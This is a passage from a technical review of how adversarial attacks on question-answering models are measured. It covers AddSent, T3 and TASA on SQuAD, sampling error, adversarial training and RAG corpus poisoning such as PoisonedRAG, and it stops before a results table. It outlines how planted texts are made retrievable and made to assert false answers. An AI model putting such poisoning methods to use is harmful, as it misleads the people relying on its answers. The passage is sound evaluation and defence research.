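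Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for human readers. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of the attacked texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. The attack scored much better on automatic measures. It chose replacement words with a model that fills in blanks, much as QA-Attack does, and such a model can easily produce an antonym. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found only weak correlations between two similarity scores and human ratings, and advises against using automatic scores alone.

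Researchers now also use language models to check validity. *S1-Evo* (2026), a study of attacks on typed decision models, used them to check 400 successfully attacked inputs. On average, they judged the correct answer to be unchanged in 96.75% of cases. *LBA* (2026) also tested GPT-4o on clean text as a control. GPT-4o correctly labeled 91.5% of the original movie reviews, but only 61–66% of those altered by five attacks on BERT. Some of that fall must come from changed meanings, but the altered words may also have misled GPT-4o, so it is unclear how many correct labels changed.

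*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that language-model judges are unreliable for measuring robustness, at least when they decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. For some attacks, one positive verdict was weak evidence that the attack had worked. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each attack and each target, because unequal errors can create an apparent difference where none exists. In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other.

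### Natural text and strong attacks

Wang and colleagues also had people compare 600 pairs of sentences, each with one from word-level T3 and one from sentence-level T3. At least five people judged each pair. The better-liked version does less damage:

| T3 version | Share of votes for quality, SQuAD (%) | BERT, exact match | BiDAF, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | 69.5 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
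| Word-level | 30.5 | 29.3 | 15.0 |

The results for Yelp reviews were similar, with 65.67% of votes for the sentence-level text. With the more natural text, the attack's effect on exact match is 38% smaller for BERT and 32% smaller for BiDAF.

But better writing did not help people answer correctly. Their F1 was 81.8 with sentence-level text and 82.9 with word-level text, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 questions. Cao and colleagues' raters also ranked T3's text last of the three attacks for quality, with an average rank of 2.64 out of 3, yet T3 had the best score for preserving the answer. A garbled sentence at the end of a passage looks bad but is easy to ignore, whereas a fluent synonym inside the passage can change a fact, so researchers should report quality and validity separately.

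Requiring better text does not always weaken an attack much. When Cao and colleagues removed TASA's filter for fluency and similarity, BERT's F1 under attack fell only from 50.9 to 49.2, while grammar errors rose from 2.98 to 3.36 per 100 tokens.

### Questions missing from the average

Attacks often produce no text for some questions. Jia and Liang keep those questions in the average with their original passages. Cao and colleagues leave them out, so each attack in their comparison has a different set of questions. SQuAD's development set has 10,570. The last two columns below estimate what exact match would be over all of them, either with the missing questions at BERT's clean average of 80.9 or with all of them wrong or all right:

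| Attack on BERT | Questions scored | Published exact match | Missing questions at clean average | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 7,919 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 50.3–75.4 |
| T3 | 9,622 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 65.2–74.2 |
| TASA | 9,559 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 36.2–45.8 |

TASA leads under any assumption about the missing questions. TextFooler's published lead of 4.5 points over T3 shrinks to less than 2 points if those questions are average, and could disappear under other assumptions.

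Cao and colleagues' AddSent score overstates BERT's performance under attack because it includes unaltered passages. If 1,000 of the 3,560 entries are unaltered and BERT scored its usual 88.2 F1 on those, it averaged about 55 on the altered ones, not the published 64.6.

On NewsQA, BERT's exact match was 39.5 under T3 and 39.6 under TASA, but T3 produced text for 3,865 of the 4,212 questions and TASA for only 2,860. If BERT scored its clean average of 51.6 on the missing questions, its exact match over the whole dataset would be 40.5 under T3 and 43.5 under TASA, so T3 would lower exact match more.

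### Two very different scores for T3

Cao and colleagues report a much weaker T3 than its developers do. In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, BERT's exact match was 32.3 with text built on another BERT and 52.8 with text built on BiDAF. Cao and colleagues used the published T3 code in its black-box setting and got 71.63. They say that they tried to reproduce the published results of the earlier attacks, but that the original configurations were quite different from theirs. Several differences could matter:

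- **The surrogate.** Cao and colleagues do not name the model on which they built the text. If it was not a BERT, 52.8 is the closer comparison.
- **The target.** They chose the setting that steers the model towards a fake answer. Wang and colleagues' answer-targeted text gave 45.2 and 51.7 on transfer.
- **The sentences.** The rating form includes an added sentence, almost certainly from T3, that begins "Some and his wife" and contains two placeholders for unknown words. The examples that Wang and colleagues print have no such gaps, so the two autoencoders may have differed in vocabulary or training.
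- **The BERT model.** Each group trained its own copy. Their clean exact match was nearly the same, at 81.2 and 80.9, but models with equal clean scores can differ under attack.
- **The questions.** Wang and colleagues used a sample of 1,000, and Cao and colleagues used the 9,622 for which T3 produced text.

The missing questions cannot explain the gap, because exact match would still be 65.2 even if BERT had answered all of them incorrectly. The published results do not separate the other causes. Testing Cao and colleagues' BERT on Wang and colleagues' original sentences would show whether the text or the model caused the gap.

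The gap affects the claim that TASA is the stronger attack. TASA's 40.1 is far below the 71.6 that Cao and colleagues measured for T3, but above the 32.3 that Wang and colleagues got by transfer between two BERT models.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect rerun on 1,000 different questions would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *s* (between 0 and 1) when each of *n* answers is right or wrong:

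SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. On 1,000 questions, that is 3.1 points for an exact match of 50%, 2.8 points for BERT's score of 29.3%, and 2.4 points for its clean score of 81.2%. For F1, the formula makes the interval slightly too wide, because partial credit makes the scores less spread out.

A difference between two scores has a wider margin, since both can be off:

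margin = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here it is for some of Wang and colleagues' results on BERT:

| Comparison | Exact match | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 word-level, white-box, against AddSent | 29.3, 46.8 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| T3 word-level on a second BERT, front against middle | 31.9, 39.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| T3 word-level, original BERT against second BERT | 29.3, 32.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| T3 sentence-level, white-box, against AddSent | 49.1, 46.8 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
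| T3 answer-targeted, transferred between BERTs, against AddSent | 45.2, 46.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Only the first two differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. The last one matters because Wang and colleagues say that all their methods beat AddSent when the text is transferred between models of the same architecture. On BERT, the answer-targeted version's lead is too small to support that. On BiDAF, its lead is 4.8 points (20.5 against 25.3), which is larger than the margin of 3.7.

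These margins are calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples. When both attacks use the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference for each question first, which usually gives a smaller margin. The 2.3-point difference between sentence-level T3 and AddSent is a net difference of 23 questions. If the two attacks had different outcomes on 200 questions, the margin would be 2.8 points and the difference could still be due to chance. If they had different outcomes on only 100, the margin would be 2.0 points and the difference would probably be real. We can't tell from the published averages how many questions had different outcomes.

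SQuAD also has several questions per paragraph, and a model that misunderstands the paragraph may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H. The adjustment probably matters little for a random sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions, because few of them share a paragraph. For a score on the full development set, the margin of error is about 1 point if the questions are treated as independent, but it would be about 3 points if the answers were as closely related as on DROP. A 2026 NIST report uses a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is, which can measure the uncertainty more efficiently.

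The human controls are less precise than the model scores. With 100 questions, the formula gives a margin of about 7 points for the human score of 82.9 under T3, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred examples. T3's true effect on people may therefore be much smaller than the measured 8-point fall, or about twice as large.

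## What a fall in score says about the model

There is more than one way to express a fall, even when the attacked examples are valid and the fall is too large for chance. With C for the clean score and D for the score under attack, as before:

score left = D

points lost = C − D

share lost = (C − D) / C

The score under attack indicates how many right answers a user can expect during an attack. On exact match, the drop in points is the number of extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Dividing this drop by the original score gives the share of the score lost. On exact match, this share equals the attack success rate for a classifier, measured over the inputs it originally got right, as long as wrong answers stay wrong under attack.

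### BERT against BiDAF

Wang and colleagues relied on points lost when they called BERT insecure. Here are all three measures for that attack and two others on the same questions:

| Attack | Score left, BERT / BiDAF | Points lost, BERT / BiDAF | Share lost, BERT / BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3, position-targeted | 33.2 / 17.6 | 55.4 / 53.0 | 63% / 75% |
| T3, answer-targeted | 47.3 / 23.6 | 41.3 / 47.0 | 47% / 67% |
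| AddSent | 52.6 / 32.0 | 36.0 / 38.6 | 41% / 55% |

BERT does better than BiDAF in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, BiDAF does better by 2.4 points, which is a small difference for 1,000 questions. An F1 of 33.2 is low enough to call BERT insecure, but these results do not show that it is less secure than BiDAF.

Comparing the share of its score that each model loses is also flawed, because BERT's correct answers include some to harder questions that BiDAF missed, and those answers may be easier for an attack to change. A fairer comparison would use only questions both models answered correctly before the attack.

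### Sixteen models in three orders

The choice of measure matters even more for the sixteen models that Jia and Liang attacked with AddSent. The number in brackets is the model's rank, with 1 for the most robust:

| Model | Clean F1 | Score left | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 (5) | 41.7 (11) | 51.4% (7) |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 35.0 (10) | 45.1 (14) | 56.3% (13) |
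| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 (12) | 45.8 (15) | 57.3% (14) |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 46.2 (2) | 32.9 (4) | 41.6% (2) |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 37.4 (9) | 41.4 (10) | 52.5% (9) |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 (7) | 40.7 (8) | 51.8% (8) |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 (1) | 31.9 (3) | 40.6% (1) |
| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 39.4 (5) | 38.8 (7) | 49.6% (6) |
| MPCM, single | 77.0 | 40.3 (3) | 36.7 (5) | 47.7% (4) |
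| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 33.9 (13) | 43.0 (12) | 55.9% (12) |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 39.5 (4) | 36.7 (5) | 48.2% (5) |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 (11) | 41.2 (9) | 54.6% (11) |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 (14) | 46.0 (16) | 61.0% (15) |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 (15) | 44.1 (13) | 61.8% (16) |
| DCR | 69.3 | 37.8 (8) | 31.5 (2) | 45.5% (3) |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 (16) | 27.2 (1) | 54.0% (10) |

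Logistic regression, the simple baseline published with SQuAD, loses the fewest points under attack but also has the lowest score afterward. It ranks tenth for robustness when the loss is measured as a share of the clean score, behind the ReasoNet ensemble, which has the highest clean score. Counting points lost makes weak models look robust because they have fewer points to lose.

The fall in score also penalises improvements in the clean score. Five of the models have both a single and an ensemble version. On average, the ensembles score 3.0 points higher on clean passages and 0.5 points higher under attack. Their scores therefore fall by 2.5 points more, even though they are slightly better in both conditions.

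Mnemonic Reader does well by every measure. Jia and Liang suggest this is because one of its layers relates distant parts of the passage to each other, which may help it find all the evidence for the right answer. They did not test this explanation.

Low clean scores cause the same difficulty with newer models. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on the medical questions of MedQA fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with a conflicting document added and to 24.56% with an adversarial one. The model lost 35% and 30% of its correct answers, although its accuracy fell by only 12.3 and 10.5 points. All three percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 57, so the test may have been very small. With 57 questions, the losses would be seven and six answers.

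### Overstability

None of these measures shows which weakness caused a fall in score. Jia and Liang attribute the fall to overstability, a model's failure to notice that a changed word changes the meaning.

In 96.6% of the models' failures under AddSent, the predicted answer came from the inserted sentence. People who answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the attacked one took their answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time, so most of their errors were probably ordinary mistakes. But the inserted sentence makes up only about a tenth of a typical passage, so 27.3% is more than random slips would produce, and the sentence probably did mislead some people.

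The questions on which the attack failed also fit the explanation. For the BiDAF ensemble, 32.7% of the questions on which AddSent failed had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it succeeded. The odds of the attack failing were about 3.6 times as high for these short questions as for longer ones. AddSent may change only one word of the question. The inserted sentence still matches the other words of a long question, but changing one word of a short question can make the sentence irrelevant.

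The ensemble also answered correctly more often when the passage repeated part of the question word for word. A four-word phrase from the question appeared in the passage for 41.5% of the ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. In those cases the true answer sentence may have matched the question at least as well as the fake one did. A model can therefore answer correctly under AddSent through the same word matching that makes it fail on other questions, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it distinguished the two sentences by meaning.

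Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined which question words a model relies on. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty question x′ and moves in small steps to the real question x. It adds up the gradient of the answer's probability F along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is one number in the question's embeddings, and a word's score is the sum over its numbers. The scores of all the words add up to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one. For QANet, Jia and Liang's attacks were 50% more likely to succeed when the inserted sentence contained the nouns with the highest scores. The model often gave other important words little weight, so changing them had little effect on its answer.

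Mudrakarta and colleagues also found overstability to changes in the question. A model that answers questions about images answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were and when asked how spherical they were. They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". On questions the model had answered correctly, its answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time.

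A fall under a different kind of attack can reveal the opposite weakness, oversensitivity. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, replaced a quarter of the characters in SQuAD passages with lookalikes but left the answer unchanged. BERT's errors rose from 1,732 to 4,028, although two annotators could not tell the altered text from the original. Paraphrasing every sentence except the one with the answer raised errors only to 1,766.

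Wu and colleagues found no link between question length and errors in any of their tests, but long answers were more likely to be wrong. The advantage of short questions under AddSent therefore seems to come from how that attack builds its sentences, not from a general property of reading models.

### Answering from shuffled keywords

If models rely on matching words, they should be able to answer questions from ungrammatical text. Cao and colleagues tested this before designing TASA. They edited only the sentence containing the answer and left the answer itself intact. Keywords are again the content words this sentence shares with the question, but here they exclude names. For the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", keeping only the keywords and the answer reduces the sentence to "was located San Francisco".

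| Passage | BERT, F1 | BiDAF, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 76.0 |
| Answer sentence alone, no other sentences | 91.1 | 80.3 |
| Keywords removed from the answer sentence | 71.5 | 51.5 |
| Only keywords and the answer kept | 86.4 | 80.3 |
| Only keywords and the answer kept, shuffled | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Only shared names and the answer kept | 72.3 | 57.9 |
| Only shared function words and the answer kept | 65.9 | 53.3 |

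BERT loses less than two points when the answer sentence shrinks to a list of keywords, and BiDAF gains four. The keywords themselves evidently matter, not just the small number of words left to choose an answer from. Scores fall by 16 to 23 points with equally broken sentences that keep only the shared names, or only words such as "the" and "in".

The scores for shuffled keywords are inflated because Cao and colleagues report only the best result from several random orders. Even a model that was merely indifferent to word order would gain from this selection, so the scores for unshuffled keywords are safer evidence.

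These tests show that keywords are sufficient for most questions. A person might also guess "San Francisco" from the broken sentence, and that would not be a reading error. The argument therefore also depends on the attack results, where the models follow the keywords even when a complete, readable sentence contradicts the match.

The datasets are partly responsible. Sugawara and Inui (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, ran similar tests on ten datasets. A strong model kept 89.2% of its score on average when the passage contained only content words, and 78.5% when the words within each sentence were shuffled. They conclude that most of the questions the model answers correctly do not require grammar or complex reasoning. Training on such questions does little to teach a model either skill.

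*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that deletes unimportant words from a classifier's input as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remain, and the model is as confident as before, while people are less accurate on the shortened text.

### The model or its training data

A fall in score could mean that this type of model cannot learn the distinction the attack tests, or that its training data never required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tried to tell these explanations apart by training a model briefly on a few attacked examples and testing it again. If the attacked score recovers and the clean score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is more likely to lie in the model. If the clean score falls, this suggests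 that the attacked examples follow a pattern not found in ordinary ones.

They measure the recovery as a share of the original gap. With D′ for the attacked score after the extra training:

gap closed = (D′ − D) / (C − D)

Two attacks on sentence-pair classifiers add a phrase to the second sentence, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". For one of the models, training on 100 examples of either attack closed over 90% of the gap between the clean and attacked scores without harming the clean score. Training on misspelled words hardly helped.

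Jia and Liang's attacked passages produced the third outcome. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap, but its clean score had fallen by 7%. QANet followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues think the models learned to exploit the fact that the inserted sentence always came last. This would lower scores on clean passages, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) points out that Liu and colleagues' follow-up analysis mostly covers sentence pairs, with little on question answering.

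### Training on attacked passages

Jia and Liang had already seen signs of this in 2017. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the SQuAD training set plus a machine-written AddSent sentence for each example, uncorrected by crowdworkers. They then tested it on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the added sentence first and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

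| Test passages | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with AddSent text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod. AddSentMod is no harder than AddSent, since the ordinary model scored almost the same on both. The retrained model apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers.

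Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two tricks. They used a stronger relative of BiDAF and made attacked passages a fifth of its training data. In one version these were ordinary AddSent passages. In the other, which they call AddSentDiverse, the sentence appeared at a random position and the fake answer was a random SQuAD answer of the right type. These are the F1 scores:

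| Test passages | Ordinary training | AddSent training | AddSentDiverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (sentence last) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Sentence first | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Sentence at a random position | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod (sentence first, new fake answers) | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Moving the inserted sentence to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned the sentence's position. When the sentence appeared at random positions, 77.0% of the model's errors were still spans from it.

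Varied training brought all four scores under attack to about 77 and lowered the score on clean passages only slightly. This is much better evidence of progress than a high AddSent score alone. But all four tests alter questions the way AddSent does, so they do not show how the model would handle T3's sentences or TASA's rewording.

Wang and Bansal also gave the model direct information about meaning by marking each word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text (the question or the passage). With varied training, this raised F1 from 77.0 to 78.9 on AddSent and from 83.5 to 84.5 on clean passages. With ordinary training, it added only about two points on AddSent, because SQuAD contains too few misleading sentences for the model to learn how to use the marks.

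Training on one attack can help against another. Cao and colleagues found that a BERT model trained partly on TASA text also did better on AddSent. But TASA, like AddSent, adds a sentence, so the two attacks have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues warn that such training works less well against unseen attacks, because a defender usually cannot know which attack to expect.

### A near-perfect score in 2026

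*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, January 2026) reports raising the exact match of ELECTRA-base, a model about the size of BERT-base, from 68.90% to 89.89% on AddSent and from 85.46% to 90.73% on clean SQuAD. Most of the gain came from training on a mixture of about 80% clean and 20% AddSent passages. Training the model to rank the right name or date above others of the same type in the passage added another 1.46 points on AddSent. Overall, the paper reports that the gap between clean and attacked scores shrank by 94.9%.

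They do not explain how they kept the training and test examples apart. Almost all their AddSent percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,780, which is half of the 3,560 entries in the released file. For example, 89.89% is 1,600 out of 1,780. So they probably trained on one half and tested on the other.

Splitting the file's entries at random into training and test halves would not separate them cleanly, because the file contains several versions of most questions, with the same passage and correct answer. More than four in five test entries would have another version of the same question in the training half, so the model could score well by memorizing answers. Liu and colleagues took their training examples from distinct passages. An average over the file's entries also differs from the worst-case score that Jia and Liang report.

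The clean score raises a second doubt. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report training on 10,570 clean examples, which is also the size of SQuAD's development set, the source of the AddSent passages. If they both trained and tested on that set, the model had already seen the questions on which it scored 90.73%. That would be consistent with the 5.3-point rise on clean passages, since clean scores fell slightly in the two earlier studies.

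Other details fit an overlap less well. The paper elsewhere gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture, and the clean score of a smaller model, ELECTRA-small, fell from 78.16% to 62.85% after training on the same proportions. The matching number suggests an overlap but does not prove one.

ELECTRA-small also shows why a small gap between clean and adversarial scores is not enough to establish robustness. After training, it scored 66.57% on AddSent, higher than on clean SQuAD. Whether measured by points or share of score lost, it would count as perfectly robust, but only because it had become much worse at ordinary questions.

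Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test their model on an attack it had not seen in training. They leave AddOneSent and other datasets to future work and acknowledge that their results may not extend to other kinds of attack. They wrote four new kinds of misleading sentence but used them only for training, and adding them lowered the AddSent score from 88.43% to 86.12%. A test on AddSentMod would have been more informative, because BiDAF's apparent recovery failed on that test in 2017. Until someone runs such a test with properly separated data, the score of 89.89% is weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone.

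### Training with unanswerable questions

Another approach is to train on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which people wrote to look like answerable ones. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then attacked answerable questions with sentences like those of AddOneSent. The last two columns give the percentage of all questions on which the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one or into "no answer":

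| Model and training set | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | Became wrong (%) | Became "no answer" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 28.7 | – |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | 24.5 | – |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 8.0 | 20.5 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | 26.7 | – |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 8.3 | 20.1 |

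With the extra training, RoBERTa gives a wrong answer under attack on 8.0% of questions, down from 24.5%. Its F1 nevertheless falls further, by 26.8 points instead of 21.0. F1 doesn't reflect the improvement because it gives zero for both a false answer and "no answer", although a false answer is usually worse for the person who asked.

Tran and colleagues then required the SQuAD 2.0 models to give their best answer instead of abstaining. Clean F1 returned to the level of the SQuAD 1.1 models, and F1 under attack rose to 69.6 for BERT, 75.1 for RoBERTa and 75.8 for SpanBERT. These scores are 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than those of the same models trained on SQuAD 1.1. The advantage held on average over five other datasets, where the attack lowered scores by 11.4 points instead of 15.2. Forcing an answer makes sense only when every question is known to have one, which is rarely true outside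 a test.

A new attack showed what else the models had learned. Tran and colleagues turned the question into a statement and put "not" in front of an adjective. One question asks which choice is typically left independent, and the inserted sentence ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent". F1 fell from 84.8 to 24.2 for BERT, from 78.1 to 21.0 for RoBERTa and from 87.3 to 28.6 for SpanBERT, or by 67–73% of the clean score. (The clean scores differ from those in the table, probably because the attack needs a question with an adjective.)

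On 38–45% of the questions, a correct answer became "no answer". Tran and colleagues suspect that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and judge from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. If so, the models are still matching words but producing a different wrong output. Tran and colleagues report the negation attack only for models trained on SQuAD 2.0, so we cannot compare the total damage with that for SQuAD 1.1 models. But a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 cannot return "no answer", so training on SQuAD 2.0 did introduce that part of the weakness.

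## Language models that answer from retrieved documents

In the SQuAD attacks, the model always received a passage that contained the attacker's text. Many newer systems find their own passages through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a large collection of documents for texts related to the question and a language model writes an answer based on them. An attacker who can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page may be able to plant text in that collection. The attack works only if the retriever picks the planted text from among millions of others and the language model then repeats its claim.

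### Measuring retrieval

Retrievers often compare embeddings. An encoder E turns the question *q* into a vector, and a second encoder E′ (sometimes the same one) does this for each text *d*. The score of a text is

score(q, d) = E(q)·E′(d)

The retriever returns the *k* texts with the highest scores, often five, and the system puts them in the language model's prompt along with the question.

If the attacker plants one text for a question, the attack success rate has two parts:

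success = P(R) × P(a* | R) + P(not R) × P(a* | not R)

R means that the retriever returned the planted text, and a* is the attacker's answer. The second part is usually small, because a model without the text rarely gives that answer by chance. A success rate of 50% could mean that the retriever always returns the text and the model repeats its claim half the time, or that the retriever returns the text half the time and the model then always repeats its claim.

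Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measure retrieval separately. If the attacker plants *n* texts for a question and the retriever returns *j* of them among its *k* results, then

precision = j / k

recall = j / n

retrieval F1 = 2j / (k + n)

Retrieval F1 has the same form as token F1, but a high value is good for the attacker. Its maximum depends on *n*, the number of planted texts. With five results, it can reach 1 if there are five planted texts, but only 2/6, or about 0.33, if there is one.

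### Scoring answers in free text

Exact match is poorly suited to language models because they tend to answer in sentences. Zou and colleagues give the example of "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" where the reference is "Sam Altman". This answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on token F1. They therefore use substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. Names for this rule vary, and *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) calls it "exact match".

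Substring matching can count a failed attack as a success. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that if the attacker wants the answer "no", the reply "I do not know" counts as a success, because "not" and "know" both contain those letters. Matching whole words would fix this example, but it would still count a reply that mentions the attacker's answer in order to reject it.

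Some studies instead count the attack as a failure if the output contains the correct answer. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. The output may mention both the correct answer and the attacker's without choosing between them, or the attacker's answer may contain the correct one as part of a longer phrase.

The main alternative is a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, then decides whether the reply matches the reference. Judges also make mistakes. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which profession two people shared, with the reference answer "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the judge accepted but the human annotator marked wrong. Substring matching would also have accepted this reply,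 while token F1 gives it only 0.22.

### How well each rule agrees with people

Several recent studies compared automatic scores with human ratings. Ho and colleagues used 1,288 answers from eight language models. *VākQA* (2026) covers spoken question answering in Telugu, *ListQA* (2026) covers answers that are lists, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) covers 300 answers from RAG systems under attack.

| Study | Measure of agreement | Exact match | Word overlap | Model judge |
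|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pearson correlation | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| *VākQA* | Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.37 | 0.49 | About 0.8 |
| *ListQA* | Cohen's kappa | – | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| *ToxicRAG* | Cohen's kappa | – | – | 0.89 |

Word overlap means token F1 in the first two rows and a related measure, ROUGE, in the third. The last figure is calculated from the published counts for three datasets together. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

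κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

The low exact match figures in Ho and colleagues' study come largely from the form of the answers. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one text, one model matched the reference exactly on 7.1% of questions, yet the best judge accepted 84.6% of its answers. Exact match errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. *CLEV* (2025) found that people usually accept answers that match the reference exactly, even though exact match gives low scores overall. Word overlap does much better on list items, where its results are close to the judge's.

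A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of answer. Ho and colleagues' best judge had a correlation of 0.90 with human judgments when the answer was a number, but only 0.35 when it was a job, because replies about jobs often listed more or fewer occupations than the reference. The figure for jobs is based on 72 answers.

A judge can get the overall success rate right while misjudging individual answers. In *ToxicRAG*, the judge counted 203 successful attacks and people counted 202, but they disagreed on 15 of the 300 answers. Those errors almost cancelled out, but errors can also all go in the same direction. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a judge disagreed with the human majority on only two of 100 answers, both times counting a hedged reply as agreement with the false claim.

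Dahal and Xiong (2026) show in *Prevented is Not Protected* how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. They planted one text per question, tested defences on the same 100 questions per dataset, and scored the saved answers by both rules. TrustRAG is a defence that filters the retrieved texts and tries to resolve conflicts between them. KeywordAgg is a version of another published defence.

| Dataset and defence | Answers containing the attacker's answer | Answers endorsing it, by the judge |
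|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defence | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, no defence | 64 | 42 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

Substring matching shows TrustRAG having no effect on HotpotQA and coming second to KeywordAgg on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. The judge's count shows it working well on HotpotQA and clearly beating KeywordAgg on Natural Questions.

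The total on HotpotQA stayed at 60 with TrustRAG because the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies. They confirmed 16 of the 20 disappearances as prevented attacks, but only six of the 20 new appearances as successful attacks. In the other 14, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. The judge's figures are also approximate, since its verdict was uncertain for nine of the undefended answers and ten of the defended ones.

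On HotpotQA, substring matching finds the attacker's answer in some replies even when no text has been planted. In a test without planted text, Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt, and the number of replies containing the attacker's answer fell by 13. At least 13 of the 100 replies without the warning must therefore have contained it. Some HotpotQA questions ask the model to compare two things, so a correct reply may well mention the wrong one.

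### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues first posted PoisonedRAG in 2024, and later studies usually compare their attacks with it. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants five texts. Each text has one part meant to get it retrieved and another, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact.

In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question as the first part of the text, since hardly any text is more similar to it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to raise the text's similarity score. The attacker has no access in either setting to the language model that writes the answer or to the other texts in the collection. "White-box" therefore refers only to the retriever here, whereas T3 used the gradients of the model that gave the answer.

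Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three datasets. These are the results with PaLM 2, a Google model, scored by substring matching:

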